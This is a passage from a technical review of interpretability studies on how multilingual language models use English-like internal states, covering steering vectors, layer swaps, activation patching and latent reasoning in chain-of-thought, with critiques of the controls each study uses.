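Languages with a higher native-to-English log ratio tend to have worse results, but the amount of training text could explain both. To test for a causal effect, Lim and colleagues pushed the hidden states toward English while the model was running and checked whether its answers improved.

### Computing the steering vector

For each language, they sampled 50 questions from a benchmark and ran the model on the English and the native version of each. At a given layer, they subtracted the native hidden state at the last position from the English one and averaged the 50 differences. For language $m$ and layer $\ell$, this gives the steering vector

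$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{q} \left( h_\ell(q_{\text{en}}) - h_\ell(q_m) \right)$$

When the model answers a new question in that language, they add the vector, scaled by a multiplier $\gamma$, at the last position:

$$h_\ell(q_m) \leftarrow h_\ell(q_m) + \gamma v_\ell$$

A positive multiplier pushes the state toward English and a negative one pushes it away. If the shared space near English helps, a positive multiplier should raise accuracy, consistency with English and positive transfer from English, and a negative one should lower all three. Lim and colleagues scored the model on questions they had not used to compute the vector, which left 850 questions per language in Belebele.

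The vector is the same for every question in a language, so it can't supply the answers and can only change how the later layers use information the model already has.

Suppose again that a hidden state is the sum of a part $c(q)$ that depends on the question and a part $b_m$ that depends on the language. The steering vector is then $b_{\text{en}} - b_m$, and the steered state is

$$c(q) + b_m + \gamma (b_{\text{en}} - b_m)$$

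A multiplier of 1 produces exactly the state the model would have had in English, and a multiplier of 2 moves the state twice as far in the same direction.

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) also assume that languages are different directions in a shared space of meaning. They use differences between activations to help models answer in another language after seeing solved examples in English.

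### Small models improved

Lim and colleagues tried a range of multipliers at layers 6 and 10 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy rose as they steered toward English and peaked at a multiplier between 2 and 3. Consistency with English and positive transfer from English also rose. Steering away from English made the answers diverge more between languages and clearly lowered accuracy. Qwen 2.5 3B also became more accurate and more consistent with English when steered toward English.

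The rise in transfer adds little to the rise in accuracy, because the two go up together even by chance.

On Belebele, steering helped most in the Latin-alphabet languages where the model had been least accurate. Gains on mMMLU were smaller, which Lim and colleagues attribute to not having a separate vector for each topic. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a sample of 50 questions can't include one from each. But a vector that represented only the language shouldn't need to match the topic. If it does need to, the difference between English and Portuguese states must vary with the subject of the question. Steering the model on mMMLU with a vector computed on Belebele would show how much of the effect depends on the benchmark.

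The best multiplier is also surprisingly large, since a multiplier of 1 should be enough if the model only needed to be in the region of English states. One possible reason is that Lim and colleagues steer a single position. Later layers keep bringing information from the rest of the prompt, which is still in Swahili, to the last position, so a larger multiplier may be needed to counteract it. Another possible reason is that the vector contains something besides the language that helps the model more when amplified.

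Steering worked best in the middle layers. Lim and colleagues expected this because the languages overlap most there, which they take as a sign that the model is using the shared space. Timing could also explain the result. In Olmo, the choice of letter had reached the last position by layer 24 of 32. Steering after that would be too late to change the choice, while steering in the first few layers would act before attention has brought much information about the question to that position.

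### Gains without a shared space

Lim and colleagues report no control with a random direction. Their only comparison is the negative multiplier, which is a weak control. A multiplier of −2 moves the state away from English by twice the usual distance between the two languages, to a region it may never reach in normal use. Almost any large disturbance can lower accuracy and make answers less consistent, so the drop in accuracy is poor evidence that native-language processing causes errors.

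Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much a change of that size lowers accuracy on its own. In Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the English direction, so it would hardly move the state toward or away from English. If the random vector lowered accuracy as much as the negative multiplier did, moving the state away from English would not explain the drop.

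The gains from positive steering are harder to dismiss, since random damage rarely makes a model more accurate. But a control with a random vector wouldn't show that the direction has to be English. To test that, a researcher could steer Swahili questions toward French, or toward the average of all the other languages. If those vectors raised accuracy as much as the English one, the benefit would come from moving toward a common center, or simply away from Swahili.

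Steering could also correct a preference for certain letters. Suppose the model's evidence on a Yoruba question puts B 0.6 logits above the other letters, but the model adds 1 logit to A on every Yoruba question, so it answers A. If it has no such bias in English, the average difference between the English and Yoruba states may include a shift that lowers A's logit by 1, and adding that difference would make the model answer B. Accuracy and consistency with English would both rise without the model understanding the question any better or using any knowledge from English.

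A researcher can test whether steering mainly corrects a bias toward certain answer letters by calculating each letter's average log-probability in Yoruba from the same 50 questions, then subtracting it from the model's scores on new questions without changing the hidden states. If this correction produced most of the gain, the improvement from steering would not be evidence for the shared space.

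### Why larger models gained less

Steering helped the larger models less. Lim and colleagues suggest that these models may have little room to improve, or that their hidden states may differ between languages in ways that a single vector can't capture.

Larger models may gain less from steering in Spanish because they have less room to improve, but this can't be the reason in every language, since even the larger models have trouble with Yoruba. A fair test would compare a language in a small model with a language in a large model, chosen so that both have the same accuracy before steering. If the large model still gained less, lack of room wouldn't explain the difference.

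The second reason is about whether one vector fits all questions. Writing $d(q)$ for the difference between the English and native states on question $q$, a researcher could calculate

$$R = \frac{\lVert \text{mean of } d(q) \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert d(q) \rVert^2}$$

This ratio is 1 if the difference is the same for every question. With 50 questions, it would be about 0.02 if the differences pointed in unrelated directions. A much lower value in the larger models would support the explanation. If anything, the PCA plots are evidence against it. The states in Gemma 2 27B form tight clusters by language, and one vector should move most questions quite well between clusters that are tight and far apart. However, a plot shows only a few of the directions in which the states vary.

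*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) intervenes more finely, by adjusting the balance between shared and language-specific neurons. It notes that earlier attempts to manipulate language-specific neurons directly had mixed results.

Results from Qwen 2.5 32B suggest a third reason. On mMMLU and mHellaSwag, steering seemed to make its answers more consistent with English but less accurate. Lim and colleagues link this to large models' ability to store information independently of English. These invented figures for 100 Spanish questions show how both changes can happen at once.

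| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in English | 80 | 80 |
| Correct in Spanish | 80 | 78 |
| Correct in both | 70 | 75 |
| Correct only in Spanish | 10 | 3 |
| Positive transfer from English | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The model gains five correct answers that it also gives in English and loses seven that it could give only in Spanish. If large models store some knowledge separately by language, steering would replace the native-language store with the English one, which would hurt accuracy when the native store is nearly as good. I find this explanation more convincing than a lack of room to improve, which would explain why accuracy stays the same but not why it falls.

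### English vectors for sentences in other languages

Schut and colleagues steered what a model writes about instead of the language it works in. Their test has 72 words, each with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. The prompt "They adopted a", for example, can lead to "animal" or "daughter". To steer toward a topic such as love, they subtracted the states for sentences about hate from those for sentences about love. A second vector pushed the model toward the desired output language. Steering counted as successful if the sentence contained the target word and was not repetitive or nonsensical.

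Topic vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were truly universal, vectors from every language would work about equally well.

But English vectors could also steer better because they contain less noise. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Suppose the model has one language-neutral direction for "animal", and the English vector has a similarity of 0.95 with it and the French vector 0.84. If their errors are unrelated, the similarity between the two vectors is 0.95 × 0.84, or about 0.8, as observed. The English vector would then steer better only because the model processes English sentences more reliably. Tokenization may contribute to the noise, since Mixtral splits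 the test words into an average of 1.3 tokens in English and 3.5 in Mandarin.

Under either interpretation, a vector from English text can determine the topic of a Dutch sentence, so the layers after the intervention must be able to express that topic in Dutch. Schut and colleagues found something similar for facts. When they mixed the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in two languages in varying proportions, accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages, so the model can apparently still represent the city as the language changes.

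### Moving the middle layers between models

Steering changes one hidden state at a time, whereas Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, replaced whole layers. For each of six languages, they trained a version of Qwen3 8B to write out its reasoning in that language. They then copied layers 13 to 22 of the English version (out of 36, numbered from 0) into each of the others.

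They chose these layers by comparing how training had changed the weights of the six specialists. The changes had little in common in the first and last layers. Between layers 13 and 22, the average cosine similarity between pairs of specialists' changes was about 0.6, so the middle layers had apparently learned much the same thing in every language.

The table shows average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. For comparison, it includes models that reason in English but read the question and give their answer in the native language.

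| Language | Native specialist | With English middle layers | Reasoning in English | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 89% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% | all |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 27% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 60% |

The models still reasoned in their own language nearly 100% of the time. The French model did so whenever the swap stayed within layers 0 to 22, but it began to reason in English when the copied block extended further. Swapping only early layers kept the reasoning in French but improved accuracy little. In Chinese, even the original block made about 60% of the reasoning switch to English partway through, so Lasbordes and colleagues ended the block at layer 20 for that language. The layers that control the output language therefore begin a little over halfway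 through the network, at a slightly different depth for each language.

This experiment includes a control that the steering experiment lacks. The French specialist's accuracy was 72.1% with middle layers from the German specialist and 72.3% with middle layers from the Chinese specialist, no better than without a swap. Mixing layers from two specialists is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, and it matters which specialist the layers come from.

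The advantage may come from better training text rather than from English itself. The English specialist was trained on the original text, while all the others were trained on machine translations of it, which could have made the German and Chinese layers worse donors. Lasbordes and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors mainly affect the native specialists. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train another English specialist on text translated into French and back, and use its middle layers as the donor.

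The experiment also suggests why steering can't help every language. Each non-English specialist did better when the question was in English, even though it still reasoned in its own language. The difference was 1.4 points for French and 5.5 for Swahili. Part of the problem is therefore in understanding the question. Lim and colleagues steer only the last position, after the model has processed the whole passage. If the model has misinterpreted a Yoruba passage, steering toward English at "Answer:" comes too late to correct the error.

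### Tuning only the last layers

If the late layers control the output language, training only those layers should be enough to correct it. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues tested this in *LINGUAMAP* (2026) on Qwen3 32B and the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM. They treat answering in the wrong language as a separate failure from answering incorrectly.

When MMLU prompts were entirely in the target language, Qwen responded in that language only 45% of the time and answered 52% of the questions correctly. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the target language, it responded in the target language 8% of the time, but its accuracy rose to 61%. Lim and colleagues' prompts have this mixed format, so their models may already be biased toward English before any steering. Repeating their steering experiment with instructions in the target language would show whether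 steering helps more when the prompt contains no English.

Tamo and colleagues then trained only the final layers, which contain between 3% and 5% of the parameters. After this training, both models responded in the intended language more than 98% of the time across six languages, with no loss of accuracy. Training all the parameters gave nearly the same result.

Training the late layers alone can thus change the language of a response without harming the model's ability to find the answer. These layers may not be the only ones that choose the language in the original model, since training can teach layers to do something they did not do before. But the result agrees with Layer Swap, in which the model kept its output language when the middle layers were replaced but not when later ones were.

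Their measurements before training also fit this division. The hidden states of English prompts and their translations became much more similar in the early layers, stayed similar through the middle and diverged in the last layers. The logit lens mostly gave English words in Qwen's middle layers, while BLOOM showed no such bias, as Wu and colleagues had also found.

On a multiple-choice question, correcting the late layers might make a model explain its choice in Khmer instead of English, but it wouldn't correct a wrong choice. This may be why steering the middle layers can improve a model's answers to these questions.

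### The risk to cultural knowledge

Lim and colleagues caution against using English-centered methods for anything beyond reasoning tasks, because such methods might reinforce cultural and linguistic biases. For example, when Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2 about the Japanese school year, its middle layers favored the American answer before the later layers corrected it. Steering the middle layers toward English might prevent that correction.

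The benchmarks in the steering experiment would probably miss such errors, because reading passages and translated English questions would rarely require knowledge that the model has only in Yoruba.

Lasbordes and colleagues did check for cultural losses, using Global-PIQA, a test of everyday common sense that native speakers wrote in each language. More than half of its questions refer to local customs. After the swap, accuracy rose by about two points in German, Spanish and Swahili and fell by less than one point in French and Chinese. These results are reassuring about Layer Swap, but the English specialist had trained mostly on mathematics and programming, so its middle layers may have improved reasoning while adding few American assumptions. Lim and colleagues' vector moves every state toward English regardless of the question's topic. Running the steered models on Global-PIQA would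 directly test their warning.

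## Replacing a failing non-English state with its English counterpart

Lim and colleagues correlated averages for whole languages. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) instead compared questions within one language, so the amount of training text was the same. They examined whether a model answers better in Italian, for example, on questions where its hidden states closely match those for the English version. They then took Italian questions that the model got wrong, replaced the hidden state with the English one for the same question, and counted how many answers became correct.

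### Questions that the model answers correctly only in English

Llama 3.1 8B answered 723 of Belebele's 900 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. Ravisankar and colleagues divided the 723 questions into two groups: 575 that the model also answered correctly in Italian, which they call transfer successes, and 148 that it got wrong in Italian, which they call transfer failures. Apart from lucky guesses in English, the model can solve the questions in the second group, so its errors come from how it handles the Italian version.

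The numbers also imply that the model answered 49 questions correctly in Italian but not in English. The study does not use this third group.

### An alignment score for one question

Ravisankar and colleagues introduced the Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI, to measure how well a model matches the English and non-English versions of a question. In their example, the premise is "I am a cat" and the possible endings are "Meow!" and "Woof!". The French version is "Je suis un chat", with "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!". The researchers run the model on the premise followed by each ending, in each language, and keep the hidden state at the last token. This gives two English states and two French ones at every layer.

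If these states reflect meaning, the English "Meow!" text should be closer to the French "Miaou!" text than to the "Ouaf!" text, and the English "Woof!" text should be closer to "Ouaf!" than to "Miaou!". DALI is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Writing $E_i$ and $F_i$ for the English and French states with option $i$, and $S$ for cosine similarity, the condition is

$$S(E_i, F_i) > S(E_i, F_j) \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

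The score measures whether the model distinguishes between the options in the same way in both languages. It doesn't depend on which ending is correct, so a model could score perfectly and still choose a wrong ending such as "Woof!".

With random similarities, a question with two options would pass one time in four, and a question with four options one time in 256. Two-option questions therefore produce many false positives, so DALI also has a strict form, which requires the matched pairs to be more similar than the two English states are to each other and than the two French states are to each other. This condition is much harder to meet because "I am a cat. Meow!" and "I am a cat. Woof!" differ only in the last word.

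In an earlier version of the paper, Ravisankar, Han and Carpuat (2025) report the similarities for an Italian question about cause and effect. The matched pairs scored 0.766 and 0.770 and the mismatched pairs scored 0.762 and 0.758, so the question passed the ordinary test by about 0.01. It failed the strict test because the similarities within each language, 0.938 and 0.984, were much higher than those of the matched pairs.

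A third score uses only the premise. It is 1 if the states for an Italian premise and its English translation are closer to each other than either is to the state for any other premise in the other language. In Belebele, the two states must be closer than those in 1,798 other pairs, so a question will rarely score 1 by chance.

### A small difference between successes and failures

Ravisankar and colleagues compared the two groups of questions in seven languages on Belebele, two on XStoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story, and two on XCOPA, where it picks a cause or an effect. With three scores, this gave 33 comparisons, each at the layer with the highest overall alignment. Alignment was higher for the successful questions in 30 of the 33, and the difference was statistically significant in 8.

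The table shows the Belebele results. The gap is the percentage of aligned questions among the successes minus the percentage among the failures, and an asterisk marks a significant gap.

| Language | Right in both | Right only in English | Right only in this language | DALI gap (points) | Strict DALI gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 608 | 115 | 40 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| German | 586 | 137 | 44 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
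| Italian | 575 | 148 | 49 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Portuguese | 614 | 109 | 41 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Spanish | 588 | 135 | 47 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Hindi | 466 | 257 | 33 | 8.3* | 0.4 |
| Thai | 482 | 241 | 17 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

If alignment made no difference, 33 tests at the 5% level would produce one or two significant results on average, so chance probably doesn't explain all eight. But the 33 results are far from independent, since the three scores use the same questions, and five of the eight significant results come from Hindi.

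Question difficulty could also produce the pattern. Rare words and tangled sentences in a passage might lead to both poorly aligned states and wrong answers, without the poor alignment causing the errors. Ravisankar, Han and Carpuat acknowledged this in the earlier version, where their conclusion was more cautious. Across 81 languages, average DALI correlated with Belebele accuracy at 0.84, and successes were better aligned than failures in 75 of those languages. On the two-option benchmarks, however, they found no clear difference in alignment between successes and failures, and they called alignment necessary but insufficient.

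### Copying the English state into the Italian run

Each prompt in the patching experiment has lettered options and ends with "Answer:" followed by a space, so the last two tokens are a colon and a space in every language. The researchers can therefore replace the Italian states at these two positions with the English ones, even though the Italian and English passages have different numbers of tokens.

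For each of the 148 Italian failures, Ravisankar and colleagues first ran the English prompt and saved its hidden states. They then ran the Italian prompt and, at one layer and one of the two positions, replaced the Italian state with the English one:

$$h_\ell(q_{\text{it}}) \leftarrow h_\ell(q_{\text{en}})$$

The later layers then ran as usual, with access to the Italian passage. The answer counted as flipped if the correct letter now had the highest logit of the four. They repeated this at every layer and at both positions. Unlike steering, this method replaces the whole state with its English counterpart from the same question.

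Patching the penultimate or last token had little effect in the early layers, because the English state did not yet contain the information needed for the answer. The share of flipped answers jumped at layer 14 of 32 for the penultimate token. For the last token, it rose sharply at layer 16 and kept climbing until layer 25. On average, the correct letter's logit overtook that of the original wrong answer at both positions.

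After layer 25, the flip rate at the last token rose to nearly 100% by the final layer, while the rate at the penultimate token, a colon, fell steeply. Replacing the last token's final state gives the English answer, which is correct for all 148 questions. The colon can influence the output only if the last token attends to it in a later layer. By layer 25, most of the information needed for the answer has already reached the last token, so correcting the colon's state comes too late.

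The ends of both curves would look like this in any model of this type, so only the middle layers are informative.

### An unrelated question with the same letter

Replacing a middle-layer state could flip the answer for a trivial reason. If the correct answer is B in both languages and the English state already encodes B as the output, copying that state would correct the Italian answer without transferring any information about the passage.

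Ravisankar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an unrelated English question that had the same correct letter. In their example, the model gets a French question about a dog wrong, and the correct answer is B. The control state comes from a question about who painted *The Persistence of Memory*, where B is Dalí. If that state also repairs the French answer, the letter alone may be enough. The correct option is also in the same position in both lists, so the control also tests for a simple signal such as "second option".

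At layer 14, with the patch at the penultimate token, the matching English state flipped 68.9% of the Italian failures to correct answers. For 41.2%, the matching state worked and the control did not. The paper plots the 41.2% as the difference between the two patches' flip rates, so it appears to be a share of all 148 questions. If so, the matching state corrected 102 answers and the control corrected 41, a difference of 61.

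The control's success rate would then be 27.7%, close to the 25% expected if the patch had erased the Italian answer and left the model choosing at random. At this layer, the unrelated state probably did little more than disrupt the model's processing. By the last layers, the difference between the two patches at the last token had to disappear, because both copy the correct letter.

In one Hindi example, the repair worked only late in the model. Caroline, a medical student, fails a test by one point, is frustrated and continues to study hard. The model chose the wrong ending in Hindi, and replacing its state with the English one corrected the choice only at layer 30, at the last token. The copied state most likely supplied the letter of the correct answer without changing how the model understood the story.

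In French, confidence was also higher for answers that flipped after a matching patch than for those that flipped after a control patch. The difference was modest, and confidence often remained low.

### From repair to cause

The experiment gives good evidence that the later layers can use an English state while the rest of the prompt is in Italian. At layer 14, that state must contain information specific to the question in a form that works in both languages. This supports the idea of a shared space more directly than the logit lens can.

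Ravisankar and colleagues go further and conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is the main cause of the wrong answers. The repair doesn't establish this. A run that ends in the wrong answer must differ somewhere from one that ends in the right answer, whatever the languages, so replacing the failing state with one from a successful run could help simply because that run succeeded.

Patching in the opposite direction would test whether the benefit depends on closeness to English. For the 49 questions that Llama answered correctly only in Italian, a researcher could copy the Italian state into the English run. If this repaired English answers about as often as the English state repairs Italian ones, the benefit would come mostly from using a state that contains the right answer. A researcher could also patch a failing Italian run with the state from a reworded Italian version of the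 same question that the model answers correctly.

The donor can also supply an answer that the receiving run never had. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (Nonesung, Siwathammarat et al., 2026) demonstrated this with models that answer questions about text in images. When the researchers copied the English state for the same question into failed Thai runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, 43% of the outputs at least partly matched the correct English answer. With a state from a different English question, only 4.4% did, although most of the output was still in the Latin alphabet. They patched the final layer, where a state is close to an output, so the result doesn't carry over directly to layer 14. But it shows why a repaired answer is poor evidence that the model knew the answer in Thai but failed to express it.

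Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient for the right answer, while copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ if a model has two routes to an answer, since restoring either route can repair the output, but breaking only one may have no effect because the other still produces the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about patching in general in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Patching alone identifies one way to control the output, but doesn't show whether the model normally works that way.

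Ravisankar and colleagues report only the first kind of test. For the second, a researcher could copy the failing Italian state into the English run at layer 14. If the English answer stayed correct, the information must also reach the output by another route. An even more informative test would take the 575 questions that Llama answers correctly in both languages and remove from the Italian state whatever it shares with the English one. If the Italian answers stayed correct, the model would not need the English-like part of the state to answer in Italian.

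Research on larger models suggests that the normal route to an answer is only partly shared across languages. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) examined the attention heads involved when Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B correctly answered questions in different languages that require combining several facts. Some heads were common to all the languages, while others were specific to one. An Italian answer could therefore be correct without passing through the same intermediate states as the English one. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* likewise attributes effective transfer to "functional divergence rather than strict alignment".

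A repair at layer 14 doesn't mean that the error arose there. The copied state reflects all the earlier processing of the English prompt, including tokenization and interpretation of the passage. For example, the Italian run may have encoded a word incorrectly at layer 3. Patching the end of the prompt at layer 3 wouldn't correct the answer, because the word is earlier in the prompt. Patching the same position at layer 14 would, because the English state there already contains the result of interpreting the passage correctly.

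The alignment scores don't fill this gap, because they are only loosely connected to the patching results. In Italian, none of the three differences in alignment was significant. If the 148 failures had passed the DALI test as often as the successes, about nine more would have counted as aligned, whereas the matching patch repaired 61 more than the control did. DALI is also computed on a different kind of text, a premise followed by one option, with no letters. Checking whether the patch mostly repairs questions with a DALI of 0 would connect the scores to the patching results. If it repairs well-aligned questions just as often, DALI isn't measuring what went wrong.

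### Other models and other languages

Ravisankar and colleagues patched only Llama 3.1 8B, and only in languages it officially supports. The Belebele results were similar in all seven languages, but these did not include Yoruba or Khmer, in which a model may not understand the passage at all.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B. They used 943 Belebele cases that a model got wrong in one language and right in another, and copied the state at the last prompt token. In Gemma, accuracy after patching rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. When the state came from another question, accuracy stayed near 26%. The other two models showed the same contrast.

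Their control is weaker because the other question may have a different correct letter. If states contained only a letter, a randomly chosen state would be right about a quarter of the time, so the 26% doesn't rule out that the matching state supplied only the letter. Their translation tests help because a translation has no answer letter to copy. In Gemma, a state from the same sentence also began to outperform one from a different sentence at layer 17.

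Qian and Scherrer found that this effect began at layer 14 in Llama. Their prompts end with the colon of "Answer:". In the other study, that colon was the second-to-last token, followed by a space, and the jump at the colon also came at layer 14. The useful information may therefore reach the colon first and pass to the space about two layers later.

The researchers also replaced the failing state with the average state from the better language, which contains that language's general features but no particular question. In translation, this was enough to switch the output to English when the better run was producing English. On Belebele, it left Gemma's accuracy at 24%, so a typical state from a language the model handles better is not enough to repair the answer. Steering can still help because it adds to the original state instead of replacing it.

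Ravisankar and colleagues measured alignment only with English, which makes it hard to tell whether English has a special role. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues compared 27 alignment scores, including DALI, across 44 languages in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026). In Qwen3 14B, a language's DALI score with English correlated at 0.98 with its average DALI score with the other languages. Languages that align well with English thus align well with other languages too, so accuracy would appear to depend on English even if any well-represented language could play the same role.

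Al Ali and colleagues found that they could generally predict how well a model translates between two languages from how well each aligned with English. The two languages' alignment with each other added little. In seven pairs of closely related languages, however, direct alignment received at least 84% of the weight in the best prediction. A Spanish or Portuguese state might therefore work as well as an English one for an Italian question. Llama answers more than 600 Belebele questions correctly in each of those languages, which would provide plenty of successful states to copy.

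## Models that write out their reasoning first

In most of the steering and patching experiments, the model had to answer immediately, but many current models first write a chain of thought, working through the question step by step. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 6 eggs, 8 eggs break, and the question is how many are left. To answer immediately, a model has to multiply and subtract in a single pass through its layers. A model that first writes "12 × 6 = 72" can use attention to read the 72 back from its own text, and then only has to subtract. Each token it writes takes another full pass through the layers, so the computation is spread over the whole text.

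A logit lens trace covers only one of these passes. If the reasoning already ends with "72 − 8 = 64", the pass that produces the answer only has to copy the 64. Its trace will show the copying but not the multiplication, which happened many tokens earlier.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured how late an answer can appear. They trained a small adapter for each layer to transform the hidden state before applying the unembedding matrix. In one task, Qwen3-32B counted in writing to work out whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The adapter gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, no better than a guess, and 0.94 after the last digit.

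*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. A probe recovered the model's answer 18% of the time, about the chance rate, sixteen tokens before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion. The rate rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

### Cutting the reasoning short

On easier problems, a model may have the answer long before writing it down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this in 11 languages by cutting the written reasoning short and asking for the answer. They used three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by training Qwen 2.5 models on reasoning written by its much larger model, R1.

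The problems came from two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 grade-school math problems, which people translated from English into ten other languages. Multilingual AIME has 60 much harder problems from an American mathematics competition. Both benchmarks require the model to produce a number instead of choosing from multiple options.

These models often switch to another language when they reason. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues started each chain of thought with a sentence in the problem's language saying that the model would think in that language. They split the finished reasoning into sentences and kept the first 10%, 20% and so on (in steps of 5% for AIME). After each cut, they closed the reasoning, added "The answer is:" in the same language and sampled ten answers.

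An early correct answer is weak evidence of hidden computation if the number is already in the text. The latent reasoning score therefore counts only correct answers that the visible text does not yet contain. If $a(r)$ is the accuracy with a share $r$ of the reasoning visible, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers whose number is already in the text, the score is

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,(1 - g(r))\,dr$$

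Suppose the reasoning is cut so that half of it is visible, and a model solves 60 of 100 problems. If the visible text already contains the answer to 15 of those 60, the remaining share is 0.75, and the cut contributes 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.45. The table shows the results for some of the languages. Average accuracy is the mean over all the cuts.

| Language | MGSM score, 7B | MGSM average accuracy, 32B | MGSM score, 32B | AIME average accuracy, 32B | AIME score, 32B |
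|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Thai | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On MGSM, models score high in languages with plenty of training text and much lower in Swahili and Telugu. Scores rise with model size in every language, but the gap remains. In English, French and Chinese, about one answer in five was correct before the model had written any reasoning.

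That last figure is the cleanest evidence of hidden computation, because the score also includes correct answers reached from partly written solutions. In the egg problem, a text that stops at "12 × 6 = 72" doesn't contain 64, so a correct answer at that point counts as latent even though only a subtraction remains.

The results don't clearly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Swahili answers depend more heavily on fully written reasoning. Dividing the score by average accuracy gives the share of correct answers the model gave before the number appeared in the text. For the 32B model on MGSM, this share is higher in Swahili (79%) than in English (71%). Swahili scores low mainly because the model gets fewer Swahili problems right wherever its reasoning is cut off.

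On AIME, the same share falls to about a third in English, so on harder problems the model usually has to write the number before it can give it as an answer. In Swahili and Telugu, the model solves so few of the 60 problems that there is almost nothing to measure.

A low score can also result from how a model writes out its reasoning. Nemotron-32B, which has the same base model but different training, averaged 0.88 accuracy on MGSM in English, yet its score was only 0.11. It often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and spent the rest checking it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, also inserted errors into the written reasoning and found that models rely on it to varying degrees.

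### The same test on lettered options

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used multiple-choice questions, though only in English. They interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b partway through their reasoning, made them answer, and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, these forced answers predicted the model's eventual choice with high accuracy from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and improved gradually. The effect of difficulty is therefore not limited to numerical answers.

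They also trained probes to predict the final letter from the hidden states. Simple probes that read a single token stayed near chance at every layer and position, but probes that could combine information from all the text up to that point did well. The logit lens also reads a single position, so it could easily miss an answer that the model has already reached but stores at other positions.

Single states are sometimes informative. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, Xu and colleagues used their adapter to find some information about the answer in the first few tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning. But the answers they decoded this way were less accurate than those the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues think the early signal is a rough impression of the answer that the model forms by matching patterns.

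### Memory or calculation

A model that answers an MGSM problem without reasoning may have memorized it, since the English originals have been public for years. To check for this, Liu and colleagues took the problems that each model solved without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts and made two new versions of each problem.

In the first version, they changed one number so that the old answer became wrong. If the egg problem had 13 boxes instead of 12, the answer would be 70, and a model that still answered 64 might be reciting. Without reasoning, the 32B model gave the old answer to 32% of the edited problems in English, 37% in Swahili and 47% in Japanese. When it could write out new reasoning, these rates fell to 20%, 22% and 26%.

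The second version of the problem had different wording but the same numbers. Without reasoning, the 32B model solved 81% of these problems in English and 83% in Swahili. The 7B model solved 70% in English and 45% in Swahili.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly calculate, which is plausible, but their test is imprecise. They counted a match if the original answer appeared in any of ten attempts, so a model that calculated badly could produce it by chance. About 10% of the edited problems also kept their original answer. Both errors exaggerate memorisation. But a model that guessed wildly would also rarely repeat the original answer, so it would look as if it were calculating. Counting how often the model gives the new correct answer without reasoning would be a better test. The reworded problems don't rule out recall, because a model could recognise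 a problem from its numbers.

### Rank curves that look alike in every language

Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to check whether the models reached the answer differently inside the network depending on the language. At each layer, they recorded the rank of the correct number among all tokens in the vocabulary. The curves of rank across layers differed between model sizes, and in larger models the correct answer began to stand out in the intermediate layers. But each model's curves had very similar shapes in all 11 languages, on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues infer that the model forms its solution in largely the same way in each language.

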